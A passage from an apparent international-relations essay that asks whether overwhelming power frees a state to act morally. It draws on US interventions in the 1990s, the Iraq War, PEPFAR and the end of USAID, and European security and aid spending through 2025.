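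Ikenberry and colleagues explain how this might work inside a government. The stakes of the Cold War were so high that American voters and interest groups deferred to officials, and officials were cautious. Without a superpower enemy, a lobby or a moral movement should find it easier to capture some part of foreign policy. But leaders should also find it easier to frighten or inspire a public that no longer has a clear idea of what threatens it.

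In the 2009 special issue of *World Politics* that Ikenberry and his colleagues introduced, Robert Jervis gave several reasons why a unipole might want to change the world further instead of enjoying its position. Nobody can stop a unipole, so change looks easy. Its interests and fears both tend to grow with its power, and people who like their present situation worry more about losing it. Many Americans also believed that peace would last only when all the important states were democracies. Jervis opens his 2012 chapter *Unipolarity* by admitting that theorists had neither a powerful theory of a one-power world nor much evidence about it.

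The enlargement of NATO, the American-led military alliance, fits Waltz's argument quite well. Waltz accepted that President Bill Clinton wanted to support young democracies in eastern Europe, but he thought economic institutions should do this because nobody was threatening the new members. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has given Poles and Estonians good reason to disagree.

Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, argued that a world with one great power produces wars. He counted 13 years of war for the United States in the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 percent. The great powers had spent 18 percent of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, and 16 percent during the Cold War. He attributed the change to small countries losing their protectors. During the Cold War, a government that quarrelled with one superpower could turn to the other, which made both superpowers careful. After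 1991, a government that quarrelled with Washington had nobody to turn to and could not be sure how far the Americans would go. It might try to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, which would give the United States a reason to attack before it succeeded.

Monteiro's count is less striking given the wars it includes. He lists Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001, and Iraq from 2003 to 2010. Afghanistan alone covers 11 of the 13 years, and that war began after al-Qaeda, which the Afghan government was sheltering, attacked New York and Washington. From 1990 to 2000, the United States fought wars on his list in only two of eleven years, the same 18 percent as the great powers before 1945. But al-Qaeda's attack cannot explain why American troops stayed in Afghanistan until 2021, long after they had driven the Taliban government from Kabul.

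In a debate about Monteiro's later book (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues 2015), Beckley objected that a unipole is better able to attack small countries but has less reason to. During the Cold War, a coup almost anywhere could help or hurt Moscow, so Washington cared about almost every country. After the Soviet collapse, a hostile government in a poor country no longer helped a rival superpower.

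John Mearsheimer's earlier theory barely covered states that had escaped danger, a gap he filled in *The Great Delusion* (2018). Liberals believe that everybody has the same basic rights, so a liberal state has a reason to object when any government violates them. While it has a great-power rival, it can do little about these violations because it must attend to the balance of power. A liberal unipole, which has no such rival, can act, and Mearsheimer thinks it will try to turn as many countries as possible into liberal democracies. He calls this policy liberal hegemony and expects it to fail because nationalism makes people resist foreigners who come to reform them. He therefore accepts much of the hopeful prediction that overwhelming power lets a state act on its moral convictions, but he thinks the result is a disaster.

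### Somalia and Rwanda

The first test seemed to support the hopeful prediction. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush sent about 25,000 troops to protect food deliveries in Somalia, where civil war and famine were killing huge numbers of people. The superpowers had once competed for influence there, but by 1992 the United States had hardly any strategic interest in the country. The mission saved many lives. Then the United Nations force that took over from the Americans began hunting a faction leader, Mohamed Farah Aidid, with American help. On 3 and 4 October 1993, Somali fighters killed 18 American soldiers in a battle in Mogadishu in which hundreds of Somalis also died. Television stations broadcast footage of a crowd dragging a dead American through the streets. Within days President Clinton announced that the troops would leave by the end of March 1994.

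The deaths of eighteen American soldiers in Somalia did not endanger the United States, and its security did not require it to withdraw. But Congress and much of the public wanted the troops home, and Clinton had no strategic reason to keep them there. Americans turned out to be willing to sacrifice very little for Somalis, at least once the mission had changed from delivering food to fighting.

On 7 April 1994, a few days after the deadline for leaving Somalia, Hutu extremists in Rwanda began killing members of the Tutsi minority. They murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. The moral claim was as strong as any government is likely to face, and the United States had already accepted it by ratifying the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty that obliges states to prevent and punish genocide. But American officials avoided the word "genocide" for weeks, partly because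 they feared it would commit them to act. After the killers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers and Belgium withdrew its troops, the United States supported a Security Council vote to cut the UN force to 270 soldiers. In May Clinton signed a directive setting strict conditions on American support for future peacekeeping.

Estimates of what an intervention could have achieved differ. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN force, believed that 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have stopped most of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2000 that the massacres happened too fast for that. He estimated that even a large American intervention, ordered as soon as Washington could have recognised the genocide, would have saved at most about 125,000 Tutsi. Even by Kuperman's less favourable estimate, the strongest army in the world might have saved more than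 a hundred thousand people but did not try.

Rwanda is the worst case for the hopeful prediction, because the United States failed to stop the genocide even though danger was absent and the moral conclusion was not in doubt. In Rwanda in 1998, Clinton acknowledged that his government had not acted quickly enough or called the crime by its rightful name. The case is also hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer's argument, which implies that a liberal unipole should be most tempted to intervene where violations are worst. Beckley's point about weak interests explains the inaction better. Monteiro's remark that the United States largely disengaged from Africa after Somalia also fits, although it is more a description than an explanation. Waltz's theory is consistent with both the intervention in Somalia and the inaction in Rwanda, but only because it allows that a capricious power might do anything.

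### Bosnia and Kosovo

In the 1992 election campaign, Clinton attacked Bush for doing too little about Bosnia, where Serb forces were driving Muslims and Croats from their homes. As president, he did little more for two and a half years. About 100,000 people died in the war. Waltz argued that the United States acted only when Senator Robert Dole, who was preparing to run against Clinton, made Bosnia an issue in the coming election. He thought it then acted to keep its leading position in Europe rather than for its own security.

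The dates partly support Waltz. In the summer of 1995 Dole led Congress in voting to lift the arms embargo that kept the Bosnian government weak, and Clinton vetoed the bill on 11 August. NATO began its main bombing campaign on 30 August, and the warring parties agreed to peace terms in Ohio that November. But in July Bosnian Serb forces had murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, a town the UN had promised to protect. Clinton had promised to send American troops to help the European peacekeepers escape if their mission collapsed. After Srebrenica a collapse looked likely, so staying out of the war was no longer a way to keep American troops out of danger. Waltz leaves out the massacre and Clinton's promise, and without them it is hard to see why Dole's pressure worked in 1995 when earlier criticism had not.

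By March 1999 Clinton was more willing to act. Yugoslav forces were attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without the approval of the Security Council, where Russia would have vetoed it. Clinton announced at the start that he did not intend to send ground troops. For the first weeks most pilots stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many Yugoslav missiles. No American died in combat, though two helicopter pilots died in a training accident. Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombs killed about 500 civilians. Yugoslav forces drove some 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo, most of them after the bombing began, and most returned once it ended.

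Kosovo is the best evidence from the 1990s for Mearsheimer's claim that a sole great power is free to pursue liberal aims. The United States went to war there in 1999, though the place had little strategic value, largely because of how its people were being treated. Clinton also cared about NATO's credibility. The choice of target fits Monteiro's theory, since no great power was willing to fight for Yugoslavia. When Russian forces flattened much of Grozny, the capital of Chechnya, the following winter, the United States protested but did not intervene.

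The United States was willing to risk little in Kosovo. American commanders protected their pilots in ways that may have made the bombing less effective, and the president gave up the threat of an invasion before the bombing began. By contrast, thousands of British sailors and soldiers died in the campaign against the slave trade. The American intervention was a moral policy of a kind, but the small sacrifice involved limits its value as evidence.

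The budgets of the 1990s support the same conclusion. American military spending fell from about 5 percent of national output in 1990 to about 3 percent in 1999. If danger had kept Americans from helping foreigners, some of the savings should have gone to helping them. But foreign aid also fell, from about 0.2 percent of national income to about 0.1 percent, according to the OECD. Much of the aid had been meant to compete with Moscow, and after 1991 the poor countries that had received it had less to offer in return.

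### Fear and ideology in Iraq

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, saying that its dictator, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to get nuclear ones. He had no such weapons. Before the invasion, the White House budget director expected the war to cost 50 to 60 billion dollars. By 2014 Congress had provided about 815 billion dollars for the war, according to its research service. Nearly 4,500 American military personnel died. Iraq Body Count, a project that records deaths from press and official reports, counted more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians killed by violence before the last American troops left at the end of 2011.

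Mearsheimer and several other realists opposed the Iraq War at the time and blamed it on liberal ideology. President George W. Bush spoke of bringing liberty to oppressed peoples, and Saddam Hussein was a murderous tyrant. If democracies do not fight one another, making Iraq a democracy would serve peace as well as justice. On their account, the United States invaded because it wanted to remake the world and had no rival to stop it.

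Deudney and Ikenberry (2017), in *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War*, reply that the war's main architects were not liberals of this kind. Vice President Dick Cheney, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy Paul Wolfowitz had spent the previous decade arguing that the United States should prevent the rise of any rival. They saw Saddam as a threat to American control of the Persian Gulf, which held about two thirds of the world's recoverable oil. They thought a quick victory would also impress other hostile governments, such as Iran's and North Korea's. Washington had never cared much whether its allies in the Gulf were democracies, and the Bush administration talked most about Iraqi democracy after the occupation began to go wrong.

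Fear also plays a large part in Deudney and Ikenberry's account. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and letters containing anthrax killed five more that autumn. Deterrence, which had kept the Soviet Union from attacking, seemed useless against terrorists who might get such weapons from a hostile state. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney believed that a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a weapon of mass destruction called for the same response as a certainty.

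The calculation of expected deaths that applied to the Soviet bomb applies here too. If, hypothetically, an attack would kill a million people and a war to prevent it would kill 50,000, war is the better choice only when the chance of an attack is above 5 percent. Cheney's rule skips this calculation by treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty. But overwhelming power can lead to the same decision without his rule. If leaders are so confident in their army that they expect a war to kill only 5,000 people, the threshold falls to half of 1 percent, and a 1 percent chance is enough. A strong country can therefore go to war over a less likely attack than a weak one can, especially if it underestimates how many people the war will kill.

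Ikenberry is a leading theorist of the liberal international order, so he has a stake in clearing liberals of blame, just as Mearsheimer has a stake in clearing realists. Comparing U.S. actions across years and targets is more informative than either side's account of motives. In 1998 Congress made the removal of Saddam official policy, partly in the name of democracy, but the United States only bombed Iraq for four days that year. It invaded five years later, after the attacks on New York and Washington. Ideology was therefore not enough without fear, but fear alone doesn't explain the choice of Iraq. North Korea was openly leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, but it could have killed huge numbers of South Koreans in reply to an attack. Monteiro's theory best explains the choice, because the United States attacked the country that could not deter it.

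Liberal ideology probably mattered more after the invasion than before it. In 2004 American inspectors reported that Iraq had had no stockpiles of banned weapons, which removed the original reason for the war. The United States stayed seven more years, through a civil war, trying to build an elected government that would survive. Deudney and Ikenberry are right that democracy was a convenient justification, but a government that cared only about power in the Gulf might have looked for a friendly general to run Iraq instead.

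In *Free hand abroad, divide and rule at home* (2011), Jack Snyder, Robert Shapiro and Yaeli Bloch-Elkon ask why these fears and hopes prevailed in American politics. They reject the answer that the United States invaded "because it could", since a very powerful state can either try to remake the world or ignore it. They argue that the costs of a war to the only superpower are mostly indirect and far in the future, so politicians can interpret them as they like. After the attacks of 2001, an ideological group around Bush saw a chance to transform both world politics and the balance between the American parties. The group was sincere about the threat, and it was also experienced in using "wedge issues", which unite one party's voters and divide the other's.

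The vote in Congress supports the argument made by Snyder and his colleagues. In October 2002, a month before elections, 215 Republicans in the House of Representatives voted to authorise the Iraq war and 6 voted against, while 81 Democrats voted for it and 126 against. Their argument explains this split better than a theory about the distribution of power could. It is less helpful in explaining Kosovo, where many Republicans opposed a Democratic president's war, or the AIDS programme that Bush announced while he was making the case for invading Iraq.

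### AIDS treatment and the end of USAID

Bush announced the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, or PEPFAR, in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. He asked for 15 billion dollars over five years, most of it for Africa, where millions of people were dying of AIDS and only about 50,000 were receiving the drugs that could keep them alive. In the same speech, he accused Saddam of trying to buy uranium in Africa. Congress passed the AIDS programme in May, two months after the invasion of Iraq.

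The State Department estimates that PEPFAR has spent more than 110 billion dollars and saved about 25 million lives, or about 4,400 dollars for each life. The estimate of lives saved comes from models of what would have happened without the programme, and it is probably too high if other donors or African governments would have paid for some of the treatment. *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid et al., 2012) compared nine countries where PEPFAR concentrated its money with eighteen where it did not, and estimated that the programme had prevented about 740,000 adult deaths between 2004 and 2008. This covers only some countries, when treatment was just beginning to spread, so it does not contradict a total in the millions. Even if the official figure were three times too high, PEPFAR would have saved far more people than any intervention in Rwanda could have.

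PEPFAR, President Bush's programme against AIDS abroad, may support the hopeful prediction that overwhelming power frees a state to act morally. The programme had strategic uses, and American officials had described AIDS as a threat to the stability of African governments, but Bush could have bought goodwill in Africa for much less. He spoke of the programme as a duty, and evangelical Christians who had once regarded AIDS as a punishment for sin had come to support treatment. Activists and Black members of Congress had been demanding it for years. Generic manufacturers had also cut the price of the drugs from more than 10,000 dollars per patient per year to a few hundred. Like the British Dissenters, the programme's supporters had their own ideas about what Africans needed. Until 2008 the law reserved a third of the prevention money for programmes that promoted sexual abstinence until marriage.

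The timing does not fit the hopeful prediction, however. American generosity fell in the safe 1990s and rose when Americans were more frightened than at any time since the Cold War. PEPFAR's three billion dollars a year was also a small amount, about 0.03 percent of American national income in 2003. Kaufmann and Pape's estimate for Britain's campaign against the slave trade is roughly seventy times larger as a share of income, and the ships, diplomats and courts alone took about twice PEPFAR's share. A country does not need overwhelming power to afford PEPFAR, and several European countries already gave a larger share of their income in aid. Power may have helped with the organisation, since few other governments could have set up clinics and supply lines in so many countries at once.

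Most of this work depended on the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which President John F. Kennedy had founded in 1961, partly to compete with the Soviet Union in poor countries. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day freeze on foreign aid. In March his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the government had cancelled 83 percent of USAID's programmes. On 1 July the agency stopped running foreign aid, and the State Department took over what remained. A study published in *The Lancet* that summer projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts lasted. The projection extrapolates from the effects of past spending and cannot account for what other donors or the affected governments will do, but even if it is several times too high, the toll would be very large.

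No new danger forced the United States to save this money. Foreign aid was a little over 1 percent of the federal budget. Rubio said the cancelled programmes had failed to serve the national interest or had harmed it. Critics in Congress answered that cutting aid would help China win friends, which is also a security argument. Realists could therefore have predicted either decision, and domestic politics determined the choice. The people who had benefited most could not vote in American elections. PEPFAR survived in reduced form partly because it still had supporters in the Senate, who removed a $400 million cut to it from a spending bill in July.

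The administration also defended its policies on moral grounds. In January 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that Christians should love their family first, then their neighbours and fellow citizens, and only after that the rest of the world. Pope Francis disputed this reading of Christian teaching in a letter to American bishops. Most people accept some version of Vance's ordering, and it is compatible with spending 1 percent of a budget on foreigners. But a government that concludes it owes strangers very little is acting on its moral conclusions when it gives them very little. Freedom of action makes it easier for a state to do what its leaders think is right, and American leaders in 2025 disagreed with those of 2003 about what that was.

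### Was the United States ever safe?

A realist might object that this period doesn't test whether overwhelming power frees a state to act morally, because the United States always had something to fear. Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads and could have destroyed American cities within hours. Terrorists attacked the United States, and China was growing more powerful.

Russia's weapons limited what the United States could do near Russia, as its inaction over Chechnya suggests. But they don't explain why it sent no troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda or why it invaded Iraq. Jervis argued that no state or plausible coalition could challenge the unipole's core security, but that other things it valued could still be at risk. Terrorism threatened American lives and confidence without threatening the country's survival. A state's freedom to act depends on the danger it actually faces,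 but how it uses that freedom depends on the danger its leaders perceive. After 2001, American leaders felt vulnerable even though their country was very strong.

China is the most serious part of the objection, but mainly for recent years. In 2006 its military spending was about 50 billion dollars, less than a tenth of America's. By 2015 Beckley was reporting that it had grown by 170 percent in a decade, and he argued that China wanted to change several features of the existing order in Asia, by force if necessary. Brooks (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, argued that the United States was less dominant than it had been twenty years earlier but still safely ahead of China. Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* describes a shift to a system with two great powers. Either way, American leaders of both parties now treat China as a dangerous rival, so the closing of USAID is weak evidence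 about how a state without rivals behaves.

The years from 1991 to 2001 are much better evidence. The United States was far more powerful than any other state, and its senior general joked that he was short of enemies. In that decade it fed Somalis but withdrew after some of its soldiers were killed, abandoned the Tutsi during the Rwandan genocide, helped the Bosnians late, helped the Kosovars by bombing from a safe height, and halved the share of its income that went to aid. Someone who expects overwhelming power to free a state to act morally can answer that ten years is a short time for a society to get used to safety. The British abolitionists needed twenty years to end their country's slave trade, even with a mass movement behind them, and no comparable movement pressed for action on Rwanda in 1994.

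### Trump on the limits of his power

In January 2026, a few days after American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, reporters from *The New York Times* asked Trump whether anything limited his global power. He named one thing: "My own morality. My own mind." He said he did not need international law and was not looking to hurt people. When the reporters pressed him on whether his administration had to obey international law, he said that it did, but that this depended on how one defined it.

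Earlier presidents also broke international law when it suited them, but they usually claimed to be acting within it or to have a special excuse, as Clinton's officials did over Kosovo. Waltz observed that strong states generally break the law when it suits them, even though most states obey most of it most of the time. Martha Finnemore argued in World Politics that a sole superpower needs other governments to accept its power as legitimate, and that the rules it creates to win that acceptance become hard for it to control. She thought some hypocrisy could help it combine its ideals with its interests. A president who says that his own morality is the only limit on him gives up some of that help, because other governments can't hold him to his conscience the way they can hold him to a treaty.

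Trump's answer exaggerated American power. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which American factories need for magnets and weapons, and that October Trump agreed to lower some tariffs on Chinese goods in a deal that eased the restrictions. The Senate had also protected part of the AIDS programme from him. But he was close to right about countries like Venezuela, where no outside power was able and willing to stop him. Waltz expected a unipole's internal impulses to prevail, and he seems to have meant those of a whole country, with its parties and lobbies, but they can be the impulses of one man when Congress leaves foreign policy to the president.

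Carney gave his Davos speech less than two weeks after the interview appeared. Waltz had predicted in 2000 that other countries would want ways to protect themselves from American power, even if the United States meant well.

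## Western Europe under American protection

France and Germany fought each other in three wars between 1870 and 1945. They have not prepared to fight each other since, although both are still sovereign and no higher authority could stop a war. Neither became dominant. Germany spent the Cold War divided, France lost most of its empire, and the strongest army in western Europe was American. If two such countries can stop fearing each other, a state may not need overwhelming power to gain the freedom to act morally.

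### Learning to be friends

In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt (1992) accepted that many states compete for security under anarchy but denied that anarchy makes them do it. A government can't work out whom to fear from its wish to survive alone. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are much weaker neighbours. Wendt called self-help an institution, by which he meant a stable set of identities and interests that lasts only while states keep acting on it.

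To show how such an institution might arise, Wendt imagined two states, ego and alter, meeting for the first time, neither with any appetite for conquest. Ego makes a gesture, such as laying down its arms or brandishing them. Alter guesses what the gesture means, partly by considering what it would mean by the same gesture, and responds. Ego interprets the response, and both form tentative expectations of each other. If they repeat this often enough, each acquires a settled idea of the other's identity and of its own in relation to the other. States learn to be enemies if they keep threatening each other, but they may come to treat each other's safety as part of their own if they keep exchanging reassurances.

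Wendt rejected the realist advice to assume the worst. He argued that society would be impossible if people made every decision that way, and that they learn how likely a danger is from what others do. If aliens landed in one spaceship and seemed to say that they came in peace, we would be very alert, but we would be foolish to shoot first and make an enemy of them.

The arming game in the first section shows how much this could matter. A's leaders should hold back there only if they think B is more than two thirds likely to do the same. A long record of restraint would make them think B more likely to hold back, and it might also change what they want. Suppose they come to count half of B's payoff as a gain of their own. Mutual restraint is then worth 6 to them instead of 4, arming alone is still worth 3, an arms race is worth 3, and holding back while B arms is worth 1.5. They should now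 hold back if they think B is more than one third likely to do the same. Wendt thought western Europe might have gone through such a change. Four decades of cooperation, which governments began for selfish reasons, could have given them a shared European identity that would outlast those reasons.

Wendt conceded that a single aggressive state can force all the others to arm, and that states find it hard to unlearn old enmities because a self-help system rewards competition and punishes altruism. A larger gap for this question is that he set aside, in a footnote, relations between a patron and its clients, in which the patron largely defines what the clients need for their security. The United States stood in roughly that relation to western Europe.

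*Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), by the political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues, examined historical examples of "security communities", groups of peoples who can dependably expect to settle their disputes without war. "Amalgamated" communities had merged under one government, while "pluralistic" ones, such as the United States and Canada, had kept separate governments. The pluralistic ones proved easier to create and to keep. A common government did not prevent the American Civil War, and Norway and Sweden got on better after they dissolved their union in 1905. The pluralistic communities needed compatible political values, governments that responded to each other's needs, and enough familiarity to predict each other's behaviour.

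Deutsch and his colleagues looked for "security communities", countries that had stopped preparing for war with each other. This test can be hard to apply. In 1930, for example, American officers drew up a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada, though hardly any politician expected such a war. Deutsch's group also found that security communities usually formed around a strong core rather than among countries that balanced each other's power. In western Europe after 1945, that core was the United States.

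### Democracy, trade and institutions

Liberals have explained the European peace in three ways, and Waltz answered each of them. The best-known explanation is that democracies do not fight one another. Voters who would bear the burdens of a war have reason to oppose it, and foreigners can more easily judge the intentions of a government that has to argue in public. In *Why NATO Endures*, Thies argues that democracies often disagree but do not fear one another, and that they need one another's approval for their foreign policies. He thinks this explains why NATO has lasted so much longer than most alliances.

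Waltz distrusted the definitions of democracy. Some American scholars had admired imperial Germany as a model modern democracy until war broke out in 1914, after which it seemed the wrong kind. He also cited Christopher Layne's finding that some democracies had avoided war with each other only because they feared a third country. In 1898, for example, Britain and France could not risk fighting over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, while Germany was watching. West Germany became a democracy in 1949 with American troops already on its soil, so the timing does not show whether democracy or American protection kept the peace in western Europe. Democracy was not necessary for calm, however. Portugal, a NATO member, was a dictatorship until 1974, and its neighbours did not fear it.

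The argument from trade is that states avoid war because it ruins good customers. Waltz replied that Britain and Germany were each other's second-best customers before they went to war in 1914, and that the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up although their economies were far more integrated than those of separate states. He thought trade was more a result of peace than a cause, because goods flow freely where people already expect peace to last. His reply is persuasive about trade in general, but less so about the plan that Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced in May 1950. Schuman proposed to put French and German coal and steel under a joint authority, to make war between the two countries materially impossible as well as unthinkable. The authority, which began work in 1952, increased trade and also let each government observe the industries the other would need to rearm.

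Liberals who stress institutions argue mainly that regular meetings and shared rules let governments see what their partners are doing, so they have to guess less. Waltz thought institutions lasted only as long as strong states wanted them. He admitted that he had expected NATO to dwindle and finally disappear after the Cold War, but he attributed the mistake to underestimating America's folly rather than to his theory.

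### The American guarantee

Waltz himself attributed the European peace to American power. He cited Art's *Why Western Europe Needs the United States and NATO* (1996), which argued that European states would lapse into security competition with one another if American troops left. Art quoted a senior European diplomat as saying, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." American protection had served to prevent such competition from the start. According to The National Interest's *NATO's Expansion*, most continental governments in the late 1940s said little about the Soviet threat when they debated the alliance, and for France the problem was Germany. American troops reassured the French about the Germans while protecting the Germans from the Soviet Union.

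In the arming game, a guarantee like this raises *s*, the payoff to a state that holds back while its neighbour arms. If the United States would step in before France suffered a disaster, French leaders could keep their army small with hardly any confidence in Germany. They would also keep it small if they trusted Germany, so only removing the guarantee would show whether they did.

American protection probably made it easier for France and Germany to become friends, but neighbours do not always need it to be friends. Norway and Sweden were at peace for forty years before American troops came to Europe, and Sweden stayed out of NATO until 2024. Nor does American protection always make neighbours friends. Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952, but they came close to war in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus, and again in 1996 over a pair of uninhabited islets.

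### Mearsheimer's forecast

In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) used the realist explanation to forecast what would happen if the Cold War ended completely, with the superpowers' armies gone from central Europe and their alliances dissolved. He expected the risk of major crises and war in Europe to increase markedly. He argued that a contest between two great powers is safer than one among several because fewer pairs of states could fight, imbalances of power are rarer and easier to correct, and governments are less likely to misjudge each other's strength and resolve. Without the Soviet threat and American protection, he thought, western Europeans would return to the mutual suspicion of earlier centuries.

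The conditions of the forecast never came about. The United States cut its forces in Europe from more than 300,000 to about 100,000 in the 1990s but did not leave, and NATO expanded. Still, western Europeans did not act as if they expected the old rivalries to return. Waltz noted that by the end of July 1990 NATO's main European members had announced large cuts in their armed forces without waiting for an alliance plan. Germany promised that year never to acquire nuclear weapons, although Mearsheimer thought it would probably want them, and by 2002 it had given up its currency. Van Evera's *Primed for Peace* described a fear, whispered at the time, that Germany had behaved well since 1945 only because it was not free to behave badly. A united Germany has had far more freedom since 1990, and its army is now smaller than West Germany's was.

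Mearsheimer was more accurate about the rest of the continent. Yugoslavia collapsed into war in 1991, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began the largest war in Europe since 1945. Both wars happened outside the American alliance. In 1993 Mearsheimer had urged Ukraine to keep the nuclear weapons on its territory to deter Russia, but Ukraine gave them up.

In recent years the American guarantee has become doubtful. In January 2026 Trump threatened Denmark and several other allies with tariffs because he wanted Greenland, then backed down. If only the guarantee held western Europeans together, some of them should by now be arming against their neighbours. Instead they have been arming against Russia, partly with money they borrow jointly, and Germany's neighbours complain more often that it spends too little on its army than too much. This gives Wendt's view some support. But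 American troops are still in Europe, and Russia gives Europeans a common enemy, which Sallust would have considered enough to explain their unity.

### Aid as a measure of moral action

Western European countries were safe from one another by the 1960s and from Moscow after 1991. Development aid is the best measure of what they did for foreigners once they were safe, because rich countries have reported it on a common basis for decades.

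David Lumsdaine's *Moral Vision in International Politics* (1993), which covers 1949 to 1989, makes the fullest case that aid has moral motives. The Scandinavian countries gave some of the largest shares of their income, although they had few commercial, colonial or strategic interests in the countries they helped. Lumsdaine argued that if donors gave aid for profit or influence, the countries with the most trade, former colonies and allies should have been the most generous. The governments that spent most on welfare at home also tended to give most abroad. Over time donors gave more of their aid as grants and more of it to poor countries, which made it less profitable for them. Wendt cited Lumsdaine's work as a powerful critique of the claim that states live in a purely competitive world.

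Kaufmann and Pape use untied aid, which the recipient need not spend on the donor's goods, as an example of costly moral action. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.33 percent of national income in aid, of which 0.23 was untied. Norway, the most generous, gave 1.00 percent, of which about 0.81 was untied. Its untied aid was more than three times the average, but less than half of what they estimate Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost as a share of national income. Norway bordered the Soviet Union for most of this period, so it did not need to feel very safe to be generous.

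Donors differ greatly in whom they help. In 2000 the economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found that a country's colonial past and political alliances influenced how much aid it received as much as its poverty or policies did. France favoured its former colonies, and Japan favoured governments that voted with it at the United Nations, while the Nordic countries paid more attention to poverty. Lumsdaine's argument fits the Nordic countries well but France rather badly.

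The rich countries as a group cut their aid from about 0.33 percent of national income in 1992 to 0.22 percent in 1997, though the end of the Cold War ought to have made Europeans more generous if fear had been holding them back. The United States accounts for only part of the fall. Between 1990 and 2000 Germany cut its defence spending from almost 3 percent of national output to about 1.5 percent, and its aid also fell, from about 0.4 percent of income to less than 0.3. Germany had a reason, since it was paying to rebuild the formerly communist east, but France had no such bill and cut its aid by about half. Norway's aid fell from about 1.2 percent to 0.8. Denmark cut its defence share by about a quarter, while its aid rose from about 0.9 percent to more than 1 percent.

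A 2007 study by Anne Boschini and Anders Olofsgård helps to explain the general fall in aid. They compared the aid given by seventeen donors between 1970 and 1997 with military spending in the Soviet bloc. In the 1970s and 1980s the donors gave more when the bloc spent more on arms, but this link disappeared in the 1990s. If they are right, some of the aid that looked generous was Cold War spending.

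Donors made some moral gain in how they used the remaining aid. In a 2004 article on sub-Saharan Africa, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that aid went together with small democratic improvements only from the late 1980s, when the Soviet Union was withdrawing from the continent. Before that, he argued, a dictator could ignore Western threats to stop his aid because he knew that the West would not risk losing him to Moscow. Safety therefore seems to have made donors more selective but not more generous. But they did not always use their new leverage. In June 1990 President François Mitterrand told African leaders that France would be warmer towards governments that moved towards democracy, but France went on supporting several that did not.

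Britain shows how much depended on politics at home. Its aid hardly changed as a share of national income in the 1990s but then more than doubled, to 0.7 percent in 2013, although the country was not noticeably safer than in 1999. Churches and charities had campaigned for debt relief and aid for years, Labour governments took up the cause, and a Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, kept the promise to reach 0.7 percent while making deep cuts to other budgets. In 2021, a year before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, another Conservative government cut aid to 0.5 percent, citing the cost of the pandemic.

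### Paying for defence with aid

On 25 February 2025 the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Parliament that he would cut aid again, from 0.5 percent of national income to 0.3 percent in 2027, to help raise defence spending to 2.5 percent of national output. Realists would expect a country in danger to move money from aid to defence in this way. Starmer said he took no pleasure in it. His development minister, Anneliese Dodds, resigned three days later. She agreed that Britain had to spend more on defence, but she had expected the cabinet to discuss taxes and borrowing as well.

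Other donors were also cutting. The OECD (2026) reported that aid from its main donors fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025, the largest drop on record, and declined from 0.34 to 0.26 percent of their combined income. The United States, which had shut its aid agency, accounted for three quarters of the fall. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) gives the change for each country. The table compares some of these changes with NATO's August 2025 estimates of the same countries' defence spending that year.

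| Country | Change in aid, 2024 to 2025 | Defence spending in 2025, percent of output |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | +1.7% | 3.4 |
| Denmark | +3.0% | 3.2 |
| Sweden | +9.6% | 2.5 |
| Netherlands | −4.9% | 2.5 |
| Germany | −17.4% | 2.4 |
| Britain | −10.8% | 2.4 |
| France | −10.9% | 2.1 |
| Belgium | −21.4% | 2.0 |
| Spain | +10.7% | 2.0 |

The biggest military spenders among these nine countries did not cut aid the most, which suggests that defence was not crowding out aid. Belgium and Spain each raised defence spending from less than 1.5 percent of output to about 2 percent within a year. Belgium's new centre-right coalition had agreed on a large aid cut when it took office, while Spain's left-wing government had passed a law in 2023 that commits the country to giving 0.7 percent of its income in aid by 2030.

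Denmark is the clearest case. It is nearer to Russia than Britain is, it has no nuclear weapons, and its most important ally was demanding part of its territory. In three years it more than doubled the share of output it spends on defence. Yet in 2025 it gave 0.72 percent of its income in aid, and was one of only four countries to exceed the United Nations target of 0.7 percent. The Danish government raised some of the defence money by abolishing a public holiday, so that people would work and pay tax for an extra day. Denmark could also afford more than Britain, because its public debt was about 30 percent of output and Britain's was about 95 percent. But debt does not explain why Germany cut its aid. In March 2025 the German parliament exempted most defence spending from the constitutional limit on borrowing, and Germany cut aid even though the exempted spending no longer competed with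 it for money.

Yearly changes in aid partly reflect refugee costs, because donors may count the cost of housing refugees at home during their first year as aid. Ireland belongs to no military alliance and has one of the smallest defence budgets in Europe, but its aid fell by 22.5 percent, mainly because it spent less on refugees. Lower refugee costs also explain part of the fall in Britain and Germany, and higher costs explain part of the rise in Spain. Most of Starmer's announced cut is still to come. Denmark is less generous than it was in 2000 because a centre-right government lowered its aid target to 0.7 percent in 2016, years before the country began to rearm.

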